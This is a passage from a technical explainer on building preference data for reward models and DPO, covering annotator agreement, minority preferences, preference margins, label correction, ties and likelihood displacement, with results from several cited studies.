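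Unanimity also fails when annotators share a bias. Suppose the worse response in some pairs is longer and more polished, so each annotator is right only 20% of the time. About half of these pairs still get a unanimous label, and 98% of those labels are wrong. Language-model judges have a similar weakness. Sun and colleagues found that the best judges tended to be wrong about the same runs, so a majority vote of the top three was only about a percentage point more accurate than the best single judge.

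### Keeping the close pairs

One alternative is to collect more labels where annotators disagree. If each annotator is right 65% of the time, a majority vote needs 11 annotators to be right 85% of the time. Adding annotators one at a time and stopping when one response leads by three votes takes fewer labels. In the example, this takes 3.3 labels on average for an easy pair and 7.3 for a close one, and it is as accurate as the unanimity rule without discarding any pairs. It uses 8.4 labels for each correctly labelled close pair, compared with 10.9 under the unanimity rule, which uses three labels on every pair it discards. The team would need to limit the number of labels per pair, because a pair with no better response takes nine on average and the result is still random.

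A better-informed annotator can replace many others. One expert who is right 85% of the time is as accurate as the vote of those 11 people. The better-informed annotators were the senior reviewers in Sun and colleagues' work and the specialists who labelled science and code for HelpSteer3-Preference.

Evidence and tools can also make ordinary annotators more accurate. Liu and colleagues required their annotators to use a search engine for factual claims and to have a language model run code. The annotators could consult other models but had to make the final judgment themselves. To test this, the researchers had the same people label three similar sets of pairs under different conditions, then measured the average benchmark score of a reward model trained on each set.

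| What the annotators had | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| No new labels (starting reward model) | 71.0 | – |
| The conversation and the two responses | 71.4 | +0.4 |
| Also the guideline and other notes on each pair | 72.1 | +1.1 |
| Also search engines, language models and the full protocol | 74.2 | +3.2 |

Before this experiment, reward models trained on the three sets had differed by up to 0.6 points, so the choice of pairs could explain the 0.4-point gain, but it less easily explains the 3.2-point gain. The same annotators produced much more useful labels when they could check facts, which suggests that many of their unaided errors came from missing information rather than carelessness.

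The human labels also served as examples for the language models. After eight rounds, a reward model trained on the filtered data scored 79.0, compared with 74.2 without human guidance. The researchers also compared several methods with the original human labels from the full protocol.

| Method | Agreement on objective pairs | Agreement on subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
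| People without language models | 81% | 76% |
| Language models with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar verified pairs as examples | 93% | 84% |

This comparison favours the combined methods because the original annotators also used language models and the retrieved examples came from the same verified collection. Agreement with that collection could partly reflect its annotators' habits, especially on subjective pairs.

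Fewer than 20 trained human annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, at an estimated $0.10 to $0.70 per pair. Liu and colleagues prioritized objective, uncontroversial preferences and discarded pairs that an annotator couldn't decide, such as two requests for clarification that differed only in phrasing. The experiment supports giving annotators evidence, but because it left out such pairs, it doesn't measure how much the evidence helps on the closest ones.

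A disputed pair may also have a clear winner but the wrong label. In the later, automatic stage, Liu and colleagues reversed some labels instead of dropping the pairs. When people checked a sample, they agreed with 92% of the reversals.

For factual errors, the team can skip the vote by deliberately introducing the error and having someone confirm that the changed statement is false.

### Removing minority views

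The calculations so far assume that one response is better and that anyone who chooses the other has made a mistake. When a disagreement is about taste or values, the same controls can remove a legitimate view. Suppose that 30% of people consistently prefer short answers and 70% long ones, and that annotators are chosen at random. The short answer wins 30% of the time with one annotator, 22% with a majority vote of three, and only 7% among pairs on which all three agree. Removing annotators who often disagree with others could even exclude everyone who prefers short answers if the cutoff is strict, because each of them agrees with only 30% of the others.

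Coyne argues that whether this is a problem depends on why the team is asking annotators at all, and distinguishes three roles:

- **Extension.** Annotators apply the designers' own preferences to cases the designers have no time to judge. An example is whether the assistant should sound excited or neutral. The designers may overrule an annotator, and testing people against the designers' labels makes sense.
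- **Evidence.** Annotators supply information that the designers lack. It may concern a fact, such as whether a medication dose is correct, or a community's standards, such as whether a phrase is offensive. Agreement is a useful check for the fact. For the community's standards it isn't, because the spread of opinion is what the team is trying to measure.
- **Authority.** Annotators represent the public and have some right to decide, for example on whether an assistant should take a position on a political controversy. Removing those who disagree would undermine the reason for consulting them.

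Coyne thinks a team runs into trouble when it recruits people for one role and checks their work as if they had another. A project might recruit a diverse group to learn what different people find harmful, then average their answers or drop the outliers. Liu and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem. Their annotators followed a set guideline for each pair instead of giving their own preferences, which made the labels more consistent but may have left out minority preferences.

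Keeping every view can also cause problems. Liu and colleagues found in early experiments, which they describe as too limited to include in their main results, that reward models trained on a mixture of opposite preferences tended to learn shortcuts such as text format. A team that wants to preserve disagreement therefore needs a way to represent it, such as recording who holds which preference or training on the share of votes.

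The objection is much weaker for questions of fact. If one response gives the wrong dose of a drug, overruling the annotators who preferred it doesn't discard anyone's values. But checking facts by search, experts or a program is still better than enforcing agreement by majority vote. If two annotators in three believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a majority vote, Dawid and Skene's method and the agreement statistics all make the one who names Canberra look unreliable. Gold questions test accuracy when a program has verified their answers, but only agreement with the designers when the answers are the designers' own preferences.

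Many pairs combine both kinds of question. For the post about the wedding dress, one summary was more complete and the other more accurate, and labellers split four to three. Coyne recommends separating such judgments, with different annotators, instructions and checks for each. A team could then require a verified answer about accuracy while recording the split over length or tone. It would still have to decide how to weigh accuracy against completeness, as Coyne accepts.

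## Which pairs reward models learn most from

A unanimity rule discards most of the close pairs, which matters only if a reward model could have learned something from them. Researchers have tested this by sorting preference pairs by agreement or estimated quality gap, then training reward models on different parts of the data. Reward models trained on the pairs with the least reliable labels learned almost nothing, and sometimes did worse than guessing. The clearest pairs worked much better but were rarely the best training set on their own. In ordinary preference data, though, pairs with a small quality gap usually have unreliable labels too, so these experiments are weaker evidence about close pairs with verified labels.

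### Summaries sorted by agreement

In the oldest of these experiments, from 2023, Gooding and Mansoor took the summary comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had collected, kept the pairs with more than one annotator, and built four training sets of 2,000 pairs each. One set had the highest agreement, another had the lowest, a third covered a spread of agreement levels, and the last was a random sample. They trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on each set and tested it on 1,267 randomly chosen pairs.

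The spread set gave the highest accuracy and the fastest improvement during training. The low-agreement set was clearly the worst. Gooding and Mansoor then compared each reward model's scores with experts' ratings of news summaries. The table shows rank correlations, where 1 means the scores and ratings put the summaries in the same order and 0 means the two orders are unrelated. Consistency means factual agreement with the article, and the last column is the plain average of the other four.

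| Training pairs | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Spread of agreement | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| Random sample | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.63 |

Reward models seem to have learned factual consistency best from the high-agreement pairs, while the spread set did best on coherence and relevance, where experts and non-experts often disagree. Gooding and Mansoor concluded that reward models learn different aspects of quality from different pairs. But they acknowledge that the random set had nearly the same mix of agreement levels as the spread set, and those two reward models had correlations of 0.69 and 0.35 with factual consistency. Such a large difference suggests that chance strongly affected the results. The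 random set also had the highest average. The experiment is therefore good evidence against training only on low-agreement pairs, but weak evidence that a deliberate spread is better than a random sample.

Gooding and Mansoor also used each reward model to train a small summariser by reinforcement learning, and scored its summaries with ROUGE, which measures how much wording a summary shares with a reference. The spread set again did best and the low-agreement set worst. The high-agreement reward model failed to improve two of the three ROUGE scores, which they saw as a sign that high-agreement pairs can teach superficial features. But ROUGE is also fairly superficial, since a good summary in different words gets a low score.

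The low-agreement set tested the effect of unreliable labels at least as much as the effect of close responses. When annotators split evenly, as they did on the two road-trip summaries, the reward model has no majority preference to learn.

### Preference strength from ten reward models

Most preference pairs have only one label, so a team can't sort them by annotator agreement. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) measured preference strength instead. They trained ten reward models on Anthropic's early preference data, each with the pairs in a different order. They defined a pair's preference strength as the chosen response's score minus the rejected response's score, averaged across the ten models. A negative strength means that the models, on average, scored the rejected response higher.

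About a quarter of the pairs had a negative strength, even though all ten reward models had trained on those labels. In one strongly negative pair (−5.86), a user asked how to study for a test. In a pair with a strength of almost zero, a user wanted help with a running routine, and the two responses asked similar questions about what kind of running or program the user had in mind. In a pair with a strength of 9.16, one response refused to give out a singer's home address and the other offered it.

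To check the measure, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 relabel the validation pairs. Its labels matched the original ones on 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the highest strength, 54.4% of those with strength near zero, and 16.4% of the 500 with the lowest. They then divided the training data into tenths by strength and trained a new reward model on each tenth.

| Part of the data | Preference strength | Accuracy on validation pairs |
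|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | Below zero | Worse than guessing |
| Next fifth | Around zero | About 50% |
| Remaining three fifths | Above zero | Well above guessing |
| Strongest tenth alone | Highest | Good, but not the best |

In most pairs in the lowest fifth, the ten reward models scored the rejected response clearly higher. These pairs aren't close, so the harm from training on them isn't evidence against close pairs. The harm also results partly from how the pairs were selected. A reward model trained only on pairs whose labels contradict the pattern in the rest of the data will learn the opposite pattern, even if the labels came from annotators with unusual but consistent tastes. GPT-4's answers suggest that many of the labels were mistakes, although GPT-4 may share the majority's biases.

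The next fifth of the pairs is more relevant. A reward model trained on about 16,000 of them, a tenth of the dataset, still did no better than guessing. Many of these pairs were probably like the two questions about running, with no real difference to learn. But a strength near zero shows only that the ten reward models couldn't tell the responses apart. A pair that differed in one false statement the models couldn't detect would also have a strength near zero.

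When the reward model was trained on the strongest tenth of pairs, its training loss quickly fell to almost zero while its validation loss rose. Wang and colleagues concluded that the model had learned surface patterns, as we would expect from the earlier experiments with easy negatives.

### Keeping only the widest gaps

Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, argue that teams should train on pairs with large and similar quality gaps. They note that most pairs have a single label. Suppose 70% of annotators would prefer the first response. The ideal loss would count the first response as the winner with a weight of 0.7 and the second with a weight of 0.3, but a single label gives one of them a weight of 1. Lin and colleagues calculate the average squared difference between the ideal loss and the single-label loss,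 and conclude that it is smallest when the quality gaps are large and consistent.

This doesn't establish that reward models learn more from such pairs. If the label is a random draw from the annotators, the average squared difference for one pair is m² · p(1 − p), where m is the margin and p is the probability that an annotator prefers the first response. When the margin equals the true gap, this is the same expression as the information in the earlier calculation, so the average squared difference is largest for the most informative pairs. It is zero for two equally good responses, but the model also learns nothing from them. Lin and colleagues reach a different conclusion because they average the probability and the margin separately, although under the Bradley-Terry model one determines the other.

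They also consider collecting more labels per pair. To estimate p to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence, a team would need 97 labels if annotators are evenly split and 35 if they are split 90 to 10. They therefore claim that labelling close pairs properly costs too much. But a team that wants only the winner needs far fewer labels. If annotators are split 70 to 30, a team needs 81 labels to estimate p that precisely, but a majority vote of 15 picks the more popular response about 95% of the time. A reward model also combines evidence from many similar pairs, so it doesn't need a precise estimate for each one.

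The experiments are more persuasive than the theory. Lin and colleagues trained a first reward model on Anthropic's data, sorted the pairs by margin, and kept the 40 to 90% with the widest margins. They trained new reward models on these subsets, on random subsets of the same sizes, and on all the pairs, and used each one to train a language model with reinforcement learning. GPT-4 compared each language model's answers with the human-chosen responses in the test data. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the language model won, with the share of pairs kept in brackets.

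| Language model | Before reinforcement learning | All pairs | Best random subset | Best wide-gap subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Llama 3B | 44.1 | 64.8 | 61.5 (70%) | 69.9 (40%) |
| Llama 2 7B | 53.1 | 80.1 | 80.5 (40%) | 89.8 (60%) |
| Mistral 7B | 47.1 | 64.3 | 68.8 (60%) | 75.0 (50%) |

Removing the narrow-gap pairs raised the win rate by 5 to 11 points compared with using all the data. This gain is somewhat exaggerated because the best share of pairs to keep was picked after seeing the results, and with 512 test prompts each figure is uncertain by about 3 to 4 points. But the wide-gap subsets did better than random subsets of the same size at nearly every share. Lin and colleagues report that keeping 50 to 60% of the pairs works best, and suspect that with fewer, the reward model learns too simple a pattern of preferences.

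But the filter hardly changed the reward models' accuracy. It raised what Lin and colleagues call calibrated accuracy, roughly the average probability the reward model gives to the chosen response. Training on pairs with wide gaps can raise this number just by making the reward model more confident. When they kept the pairs with the narrowest gaps instead, accuracy fell below 50%.

### Could the tests have detected a benefit?

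Lin and colleagues measured accuracy on 1,000 random pairs from the same dataset, with the original labels. If 400 of these pairs were close and annotators picked the better response in 55% of them, a reward model that guessed on the close pairs would match 200 of their labels on average. One that always picked the better response would match 220. Perfect judgment on close pairs would raise overall accuracy by only 2 points, while chance alone could change the difference between the two reward models by almost 3 points in either direction.

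With verified labels, the same improvement would raise overall accuracy by 20 points. The reward models in this experiment could therefore differ greatly in how well they judge close pairs, or not at all, and still have near-identical accuracies. The validation set in *Secrets of RLHF* has the same weakness, and so does the random test set that Gooding and Mansoor used, though they also had the experts' ratings as a separate check.

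Comparing outputs avoids the noisy labels, but Lin and colleagues' comparison was fairly coarse. They compared the language models' outputs with the chosen responses from Anthropic's early data, which the models already beat up to 80% of the time without any filtering. Learning from close pairs would matter more when the reward model has to choose between two strong responses. RM-Bench and RewardBench 2 contain pairs with subtle errors and labels that have been checked, so they would be better tests of whether the filter removed anything valuable.

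### Margin and connectivity

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, give a more general account of which comparisons a reward model learns from efficiently. They identify two conditions: the true scores of the responses should be far apart, and the training comparisons should determine the score differences that matter in the test.

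The true difference in score between two responses, called the margin, matters because estimates are never exact. If the margin is 2 and the estimate is off by 0.5, the reward model still ranks the responses correctly. If the margin is only 0.2, the same error can reverse the order.

They call the other condition connectivity. Suppose a dataset compares answers about geography with each other and recipes for the same dish with each other, but never tests how a reward model weighs accuracy against length. Two reward models could then agree on every training pair and still disagree about a short correct answer and a long wrong one. Connectivity measures the worst case of this problem:

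λ = smallest value of (average squared disagreement on training pairs) / (variance of the disagreement on test responses)

The minimum is over all pairs of reward models that training could produce. If λ is near zero, two reward models can look almost the same in training and still give very different scores in the test.

In the three-feature example, if every pair differs in correctness, length and formatting at once, the data can't determine the three weights separately, so λ is zero. Adding pairs that differ only in correctness determines the weight on correctness, but length and formatting still change together, so λ stays at zero until some pairs separate them. Hard negatives can therefore raise connectivity only if they differ from the chosen response in varied ways.

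Pukdee and colleagues combine the two conditions in a lower limit on accuracy, which holds for any positive number k:

accuracy ≥ (share of test pairs whose true scores differ by at least k) − C/(k² · λ)

The number C gets smaller with more training data and larger with a more flexible reward model. The formula shows why neither condition is enough alone. If most test pairs have small gaps, k has to be small for the share to be high, and a small k makes the subtracted term large. If λ is close to zero, that term is large even when the gaps are wide.

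One simulation with 16 possible responses varied how often rejected responses came from the bottom or the top of the ranking. Both extremes lowered connectivity, because most comparisons then involved the same few responses. Low connectivity reliably went with poor accuracy, although high connectivity didn't guarantee good accuracy. In another simulation, choosing the negatives to maximise connectivity improved accuracy when the gaps between responses were wide, but not when they were too small to learn from.

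They then trained four reward models, each on 10,000 pairs from a different real dataset. Each model was a single linear layer on top of a frozen Llama 3.1 8B. They tested all four on UltraFeedback, which covers general instructions, using labels from a Skywork-Reward-V2 model. The margins in the table are those that these four models learned.

| Training data | Margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
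|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's early preference data | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

Margin alone would not predict this order. SHP had the smallest margin but did better than both safety-related datasets, probably because its comparisons were more like those in the test. UltraFeedback did best, with a larger margin and lower connectivity than SHP, but four datasets are too few to separate the effects of margin and connectivity. UltraFeedback also had the advantage of matching the test data, and PKU-SafeRLHF slightly outperformed Anthropic's data despite having about a quarter of its connectivity. For a team choosing pairs, a wide margin doesn't help much if the comparison is unlike those the reward model will later score.

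Pukdee and colleagues also raise a concern about negatives made by editing. They prove that the Bradley-Terry model can describe the preferences in a dataset if the chosen and rejected responses to each prompt are independent draws. An edited negative depends heavily on the response it came from, so the guarantee doesn't apply. Without the guarantee, training finds the scores whose predicted preferences are closest to those in the data. Independence is sufficient but not necessary, so edited pairs may still fit the model, and the caption experiments show that they can be useful in practice.

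### Covering gaps of every size

When a program can check the responses, a team can include close pairs without making the labels noisier. Li, Tu and colleagues (2025) did this in *One Model to Critique Them All* for ToolRM, a family of reward models that judge how language models call external tools. A program scores each response from 0 to 1 by comparing its tool calls with a reference. A response that calls the right tool but gets one of four arguments wrong scores 0.75, while one that calls the wrong tool scores 0. Pairing each with a perfect response gives gaps of 0.25 and 1, and the labels for the two pairs are equally reliable if the reference is correct.

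Li and colleagues selected 30,000 pairs, balancing the sizes of the gaps as far as possible while favouring more complex tasks. They dropped prompts for which every sampled response was perfect, since these left nothing to compare. They also dropped prompts for which no response was perfect, since the prompt or its reference was probably faulty. Training on the selected pairs raised accuracy by up to 14.28%, but that gain came from the whole procedure, not just the balancing.

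### Correcting and softening doubtful labels

If a label is probably wrong, the simplest alternative to deleting the pair is to swap its chosen and rejected responses. When Wang and colleagues did this for the lowest fifth of Anthropic's data, pairs that had made reward models worse than guessing became useful for training.

Flipping labels is risky when the reward models used to identify doubtful labels share a shortcut, such as favouring long, polished text. Suppose a careful annotator rejects a long, polished response because it contains a false statement. Ten reward models with this shortcut will give the pair a negative strength, and flipping the label will then train the next reward model to prefer the false response. Some of the most valuable hard negatives would be mislabelled this way. A team should therefore check a sample of the flipped labels by hand, as the Skywork researchers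 did for their reversals.

Label smoothing is less drastic. It treats the label as correct with probability 1 − α and wrong with probability α:

loss = −(1 − α) · log σ(m) − α · log σ(−m)

The ordinary loss always pushes a pair's scores further apart, but with smoothing the loss is lowest when the reward model's margin m is log((1 − α)/α), about 2.2 when α is 0.1. Above that margin, the loss pulls the scores back together. Wang and colleagues found that smoothing also helped on the strongest tenth of the data, where the labels were mostly right, because it stopped the reward model from reducing the loss to zero by using surface patterns.

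A team with several labels per pair can set α to the share of annotators who chose the less popular response. If five annotators split three to two, α is 0.4 and the best margin is about 0.4, so the reward model learns a slight preference. This has the same effect as training on all five labels separately, and it keeps the minority votes that a majority vote would discard.

Wang and colleagues compared several of these methods on the full dataset. The reward models trained without correction scored higher on the original validation labels, at least until they began to overfit. The corrected versions were more stable and better overall on GPT-4's labels and on the pairs where GPT-4 agreed with the original label. Which result to trust depends on whether GPT-4 or the annotators were right more often. When GPT-4 Turbo compared outputs after reinforcement learning, it clearly preferred those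 from the corrected versions on harmful prompts, but the improvement on 100 ordinary prompts was smaller.

### Margins scaled by preference strength

Wang and colleagues also adapted the graded margin that Meta had used for Llama 2 in 2023. They replaced Meta's fixed grades with the average margin from their ten reward models, so they could apply the method to data without graded labels. If s is the preference strength, the loss for a pair is

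loss = −log σ(m − s)

For a pair with a strength of 3, the weight falls to 0.5 only when the reward model's margin reaches 3. In ordinary training, the weight at that margin would be 0.05. If the strength is −3, meaning that the label is doubtful, the weight at a margin of zero is 0.05 instead of 0.5. Clear pairs therefore influence training for longer, and probable mistakes influence it less.

For a close pair, s is near zero and the loss hardly changes. Close pairs therefore lose influence relative to clear ones, which fits Meta's results. Wang and colleagues report that adding the margin improved almost all the reward models they tried, but it didn't prevent overfitting to wrong labels without flipping or smoothing.

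### Recording ties

Forcing annotators to choose between responses they consider equally good changes the size of the differences that a reward model learns. In *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024) assume that annotators follow the Rao and Kupper model with ties described earlier, and that they pick at random when forced to break a tie. Random choice gives half of the ties to the worse response, so the two responses appear closer in quality than they are.

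If two evenly matched responses would tie half the time, a reward model trained on forced choices learns a reward difference of 0.77 when the true difference is 1, and 3.5 when it is 4. Liu and colleagues prove that the error never exceeds a limit, about 0.5 in this example, however large the true difference is. The error is therefore largest for close pairs as a proportion of the true difference.

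The error doesn't reverse the order of any two responses, so using a perfectly trained reward model to pick the best of several responses would give the same result. The error matters more in reinforcement learning, where the size of the reward determines its weight relative to the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

Liu and colleagues derived a correction for datasets without ties and tested it with DPO on Anthropic's data. On a small language model with 160 million parameters, the correction raised test accuracy from 53.3% to as much as 60.4%. On a model with 2.8 billion parameters, two judge models preferred the corrected version's responses in 55.8% and 53.7% of the comparisons with a clear winner. The correction assumes a known tie rate, and they chose their setting by comparing results on the small model's test set.

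The study had no human-labelled ties, so it used two language models to judge whether the responses in each pair were equally good. Llama 3 70B marked 847 of more than 160,000 pairs as ties and Qwen2 72B marked 3,553, or about 0.5% and 2%. The graduate students who labelled a sample of Anthropic's data marked 20% of their pairs as ties. The model with ties did better as the share of tied pairs in the training data grew, but with such different ideas of what counts as a tie, it's unclear how well the results would apply to human annotators.

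### Using agreement as a signal of strength

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses annotator agreement to teach the reward model how strong each preference is. The method puts pairs into small groups, ranks the pairs in each group by preference strength, and trains the reward model to give larger margins to pairs with stronger preferences.

Suppose a group contains one pair on which all the annotators agreed and one on which they were split. Call the reward model's margins for these pairs a and b. The loss is

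loss = −log[ eᵃ/(eᵃ + eᵇ + 1) ] − log[ eᵇ/(eᵇ + 1) ]

The last term is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss for the disputed pair. The other term is small when a is well above both b and zero. If both margins are 1, a training step raises the unanimous pair's margin and lowers the disputed pair's. The loss still penalises a negative margin on the disputed pair, so the model still learns which response is preferred. If a group has only one pair, the method reduces to ordinary Bradley-Terry training.

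The method uses only the order of the strengths within a group, not their exact sizes. This makes it useful for signals such as response time. A quick decision may indicate a strong preference, but some annotators are always faster than others, so a team can group each annotator's pairs separately.

Kaufmann and colleagues tested three signals on MultiPref, which has four annotations per pair. They trained each version 30 times on different splits of the data.

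| Signal of preference strength | Result on RewardBench 2, compared with ordinary training |
|---|---|
| Agreement among the four annotators | +3.0 points |
| Annotator's own rating, slight or clear | +0.6 points, not statistically significant |
| Response time | No useful signal |

With agreement as the signal, the reward model also matched the final score of ordinary training with about 30% fewer pairs. This is better evidence of improved judgment than accuracy on more pairs from the same dataset. Response time may have failed as a signal because MultiPref's annotators also had to rate several qualities and justify their choices, which would obscure how long they took to decide. On MultiPref's own test pairs, even random rankings did better than ordinary training for the same number of passes, so part of the improvement there came from less overfitting rather than from the signal.

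The agreement signal reduces the number of pairs needed but increases the number of labels, because it requires all four annotations for each pair, while ordinary training used only one. A team that used 70% as many pairs would therefore need 2.8 times as many labels. A fairer comparison would give ordinary training the same four labels, combined by majority vote or into a soft label. The method best suits teams that have already collected several labels per pair to check agreement, because they can use the disagreements in training without collecting more labels.

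## Why close pairs can backfire in direct preference optimization

A reward model can lower the scores of both responses in a pair without harm, as long as the chosen one stays ahead. DPO can't do this safely, because its scores come from the language model's own probabilities, which add up to one. If both responses become less probable, something else must become more probable, and the training pair doesn't determine what that is. The DPO loss doesn't prevent this, because it falls whenever the rejected response loses a larger share of its probability than the chosen one. The risk is greatest when the two responses are similar, since a change that makes one less probable tends to do the same to the other.

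### How the chosen response loses probability

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) showed in *Unintentional Unalignment* how far likelihood displacement can go in a very simple case. In each prompt, they asked the model whether it agreed with a statement, and the answer was a single token. They first trained the model to imitate the preferred answers, then ran DPO on one prompt at a time. The table shows the largest fall in the chosen answer's probability during training, averaged over ten runs.

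| Model | Chosen over rejected | Probability of the chosen answer | Answers that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Other spellings of "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |
| OLMo 1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Another spelling of "no", but also "Yes" |
| Gemma 2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Other spellings of "no", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |

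Earlier work had attributed the displacement to interactions between training examples or between the tokens of a long response, but here it occurred with only one example and one token. Razin and colleagues call the displacement benign if the probability goes to answers as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones. It was often catastrophic when the chosen and rejected answers had similar meanings.

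The output layer of a language model holds a list of numbers for every token, and a token becomes more probable when its list lines up better with the model's internal state. Suppose each list contains a single number for how negative the word is: −1 for "Yes", 1 for "No" and 2 for "Never". To favour "No" over "Never", DPO moves the internal state in the direction of their difference, 1 − 2 = −1, towards less negative words. A move of size s multiplies the probability of "Yes" by eˢ, "No" by e⁻ˢ and "Never" by e⁻²ˢ, and the model then rescales all three to add up to one.

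| Size of the move | Yes | No (chosen) | Never (rejected) | DPO loss, with β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.0% | 80.0% | 5.0% | 0.693 |
| 0.5 | 32.9% | 64.6% | 2.4% | 0.668 |
| 1 | 57.5% | 41.5% | 1.0% | 0.644 |

The loss falls throughout, even though "Yes" becomes the most likely answer. If the rejected answer had been "Yes", the difference would have been 1 − (−1) = 2, which favors more negative words. "Never" might then have become more likely at the expense of "No", but the two words mean nearly the same thing.

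Razin and colleagues proved a general version of this for a simplified model whose internal states can change freely. The chosen token tends to lose more probability the more its list overlaps with the rejected token's. The tokens that line up best with the difference between the two lists gain the most, and this difference may have little to do with the chosen token's meaning.

### A score for similar pairs

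For longer responses, the similarity of the internal states matters too. Razin and colleagues measure it with the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, score:

CHES(y⁺, y⁻) = H⁺ · H⁻ − H⁺ · H⁺

H⁺ is the sum of the model's internal states as it predicts each token of the chosen response, and H⁻ is the same sum for the rejected response. The dot means multiplying two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding the results. A higher score predicts more displacement.

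Suppose H⁺ is (3, 1), so H⁺ · H⁺ is 10. A rejected response with H⁻ = (1, 3) scores 6 − 10 = −4, and one with the same internal states as the chosen response scores 0. A rejected response twice as long, with H⁻ = (6, 2), scores 20 − 10 = 10. The score therefore partly measures length, and in real data the pairs with high scores often had a longer rejected response. Razin and colleagues filtered data with a version of the score that corrects for length.

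To test the score, they ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by CHES, took groups of 512 from five points in the ranking, and trained a model on each group with DPO. The higher the group's CHES score, the more probability its chosen responses lost. In the lowest-scoring groups, the chosen responses became more probable, which is the intended effect of DPO.

Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into another, didn't predict displacement, even though Pal and colleagues had suggested in 2024 that a small edit distance was a cause. So pairs with nearly identical wording aren't necessarily the ones that cause displacement.

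### When training to refuse makes a model comply

Displacement matters most when the answers that gain probability are harmful. Razin and colleagues took two chat models that already refused most unsafe requests and tried to make them refuse more. For each unsafe prompt, they sampled two responses from the model being trained and had a judge model label each as a refusal or not. They marked refusals as preferred over non-refusals and used a small reward model to break ties.

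DPO instead made the models refuse less often. On the training prompts, the refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with similar falls on held-out prompts. Refusing was the only goal of the training, so the models weren't trading safety for helpfulness.

In over 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals, so the rejected response was usually a false negative. Breaking the ties at random gave similar results, which suggests that it hardly mattered which refusal was marked as chosen. Training against a good refusal would probably do some damage even without displacement of the chosen one. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against training DPO on ties, but weaker evidence against using negatives that are worse than the chosen response but close to it.

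Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-corrected CHES scores raised refusal rates above their starting level instead of lowering them. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but keeping more made the rates fall again. Adding an imitation term, which directly rewards a high probability for the chosen response, to the DPO loss also prevented the fall but raised refusals less than filtering did. The CHES filter mostly kept pairs with one refusal and one harmful answer, which are also easy for people to label.

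This result seems to conflict with *More is Less*, which found that a model's own responses made the safest training pairs. But *More is Less* paired the best and worst of a model's responses, while Razin and colleagues paired whichever two they sampled. Razin and colleagues also note that DPO often works well for general instructions, where displacement may usually be benign.

### Removing the pairs a model finds hardest

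Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* that some pairs are too difficult for the model being trained. They split the data in half, trained a model on one half with DPO, and measured its loss on the other half. They repeated this until three models had scored each pair, and called the pairs with the highest average loss difficult. The order of difficulty was fairly stable. DPO-trained models with 2 to 9 billion parameters learned to rank the same test pairs early and the same ones late, even when the training subset and random seed changed.

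Their method, Selective DPO, trains only on the easier pairs, which for UltraFeedback meant the easiest half. The main test was AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model compares answers to 805 prompts with those of GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023. Its length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's preference for longer answers.

| Starting model | Ordinary DPO | DPO with labels flipped by a reward model | Selective DPO |
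|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 15.1% | 15.4% | 27.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 18.2% | 19.1% | 24.9% |

Because wrong labels could explain a high loss, Gao and colleagues also flipped the labels of the most difficult 40% of a smaller dataset. Performance still dropped when training reached those pairs, so they concluded that label noise wasn't the main cause. But flipping every label helps only if most of them are wrong. If 45% of these labels were wrong, flipping them all would leave 55% wrong, and if the two responses in a pair were equally good, neither label would be right. The test therefore rules out that most of the labels were reversed, but many could still be unreliable. The harm was also smaller on the dataset with cleaner labels, which is consistent with label noise contributing to it.

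Better evidence for their explanation comes from model size. They trained Qwen2.5 models on pairs sorted from easy to difficult and fitted a curve to the win rate. The curve peaked after 64% of the data for the 3-billion-parameter model and after 81% for the 14-billion-parameter model. If the difficult pairs had only random labels, a larger model should not have learned more from them, although it might have been harmed less easily. A 7-billion-parameter model improved less when trained on an ordering made by 3-billion-parameter models than when trained on its own ordering.

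Gao and colleagues acknowledge that Selective DPO tends to favour longer answers and that they tested the principle only for DPO.

### How bad the rejected response should be

Selecting from existing pairs changes the prompts, the chosen responses and the rejected responses all at once. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) kept the prompts fixed and varied the two responses. They sampled 200 responses to each prompt from the model they wanted to train and scored them with the reward model ArmoRM. For each prompt, they picked the responses with the highest and lowest scores, the one nearest the mean, and those nearest to one and two standard deviations above and below it. These seven responses form 21 pairs. The researchers trained each of four starting models separately on each kind of pair.

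The response that worked best as the rejected one usually scored two standard deviations below the mean. If the scores are normally distributed, only about 5 of the 200 responses score lower, so it is still a poor response. Pairing it with a response two standard deviations above the mean gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct a length-controlled win rate of 48.18%, about 3 points more than pairing the best response with the worst. When the rejected response was one standard deviation above the mean, and so better than most, the win rate was only 34.63%.

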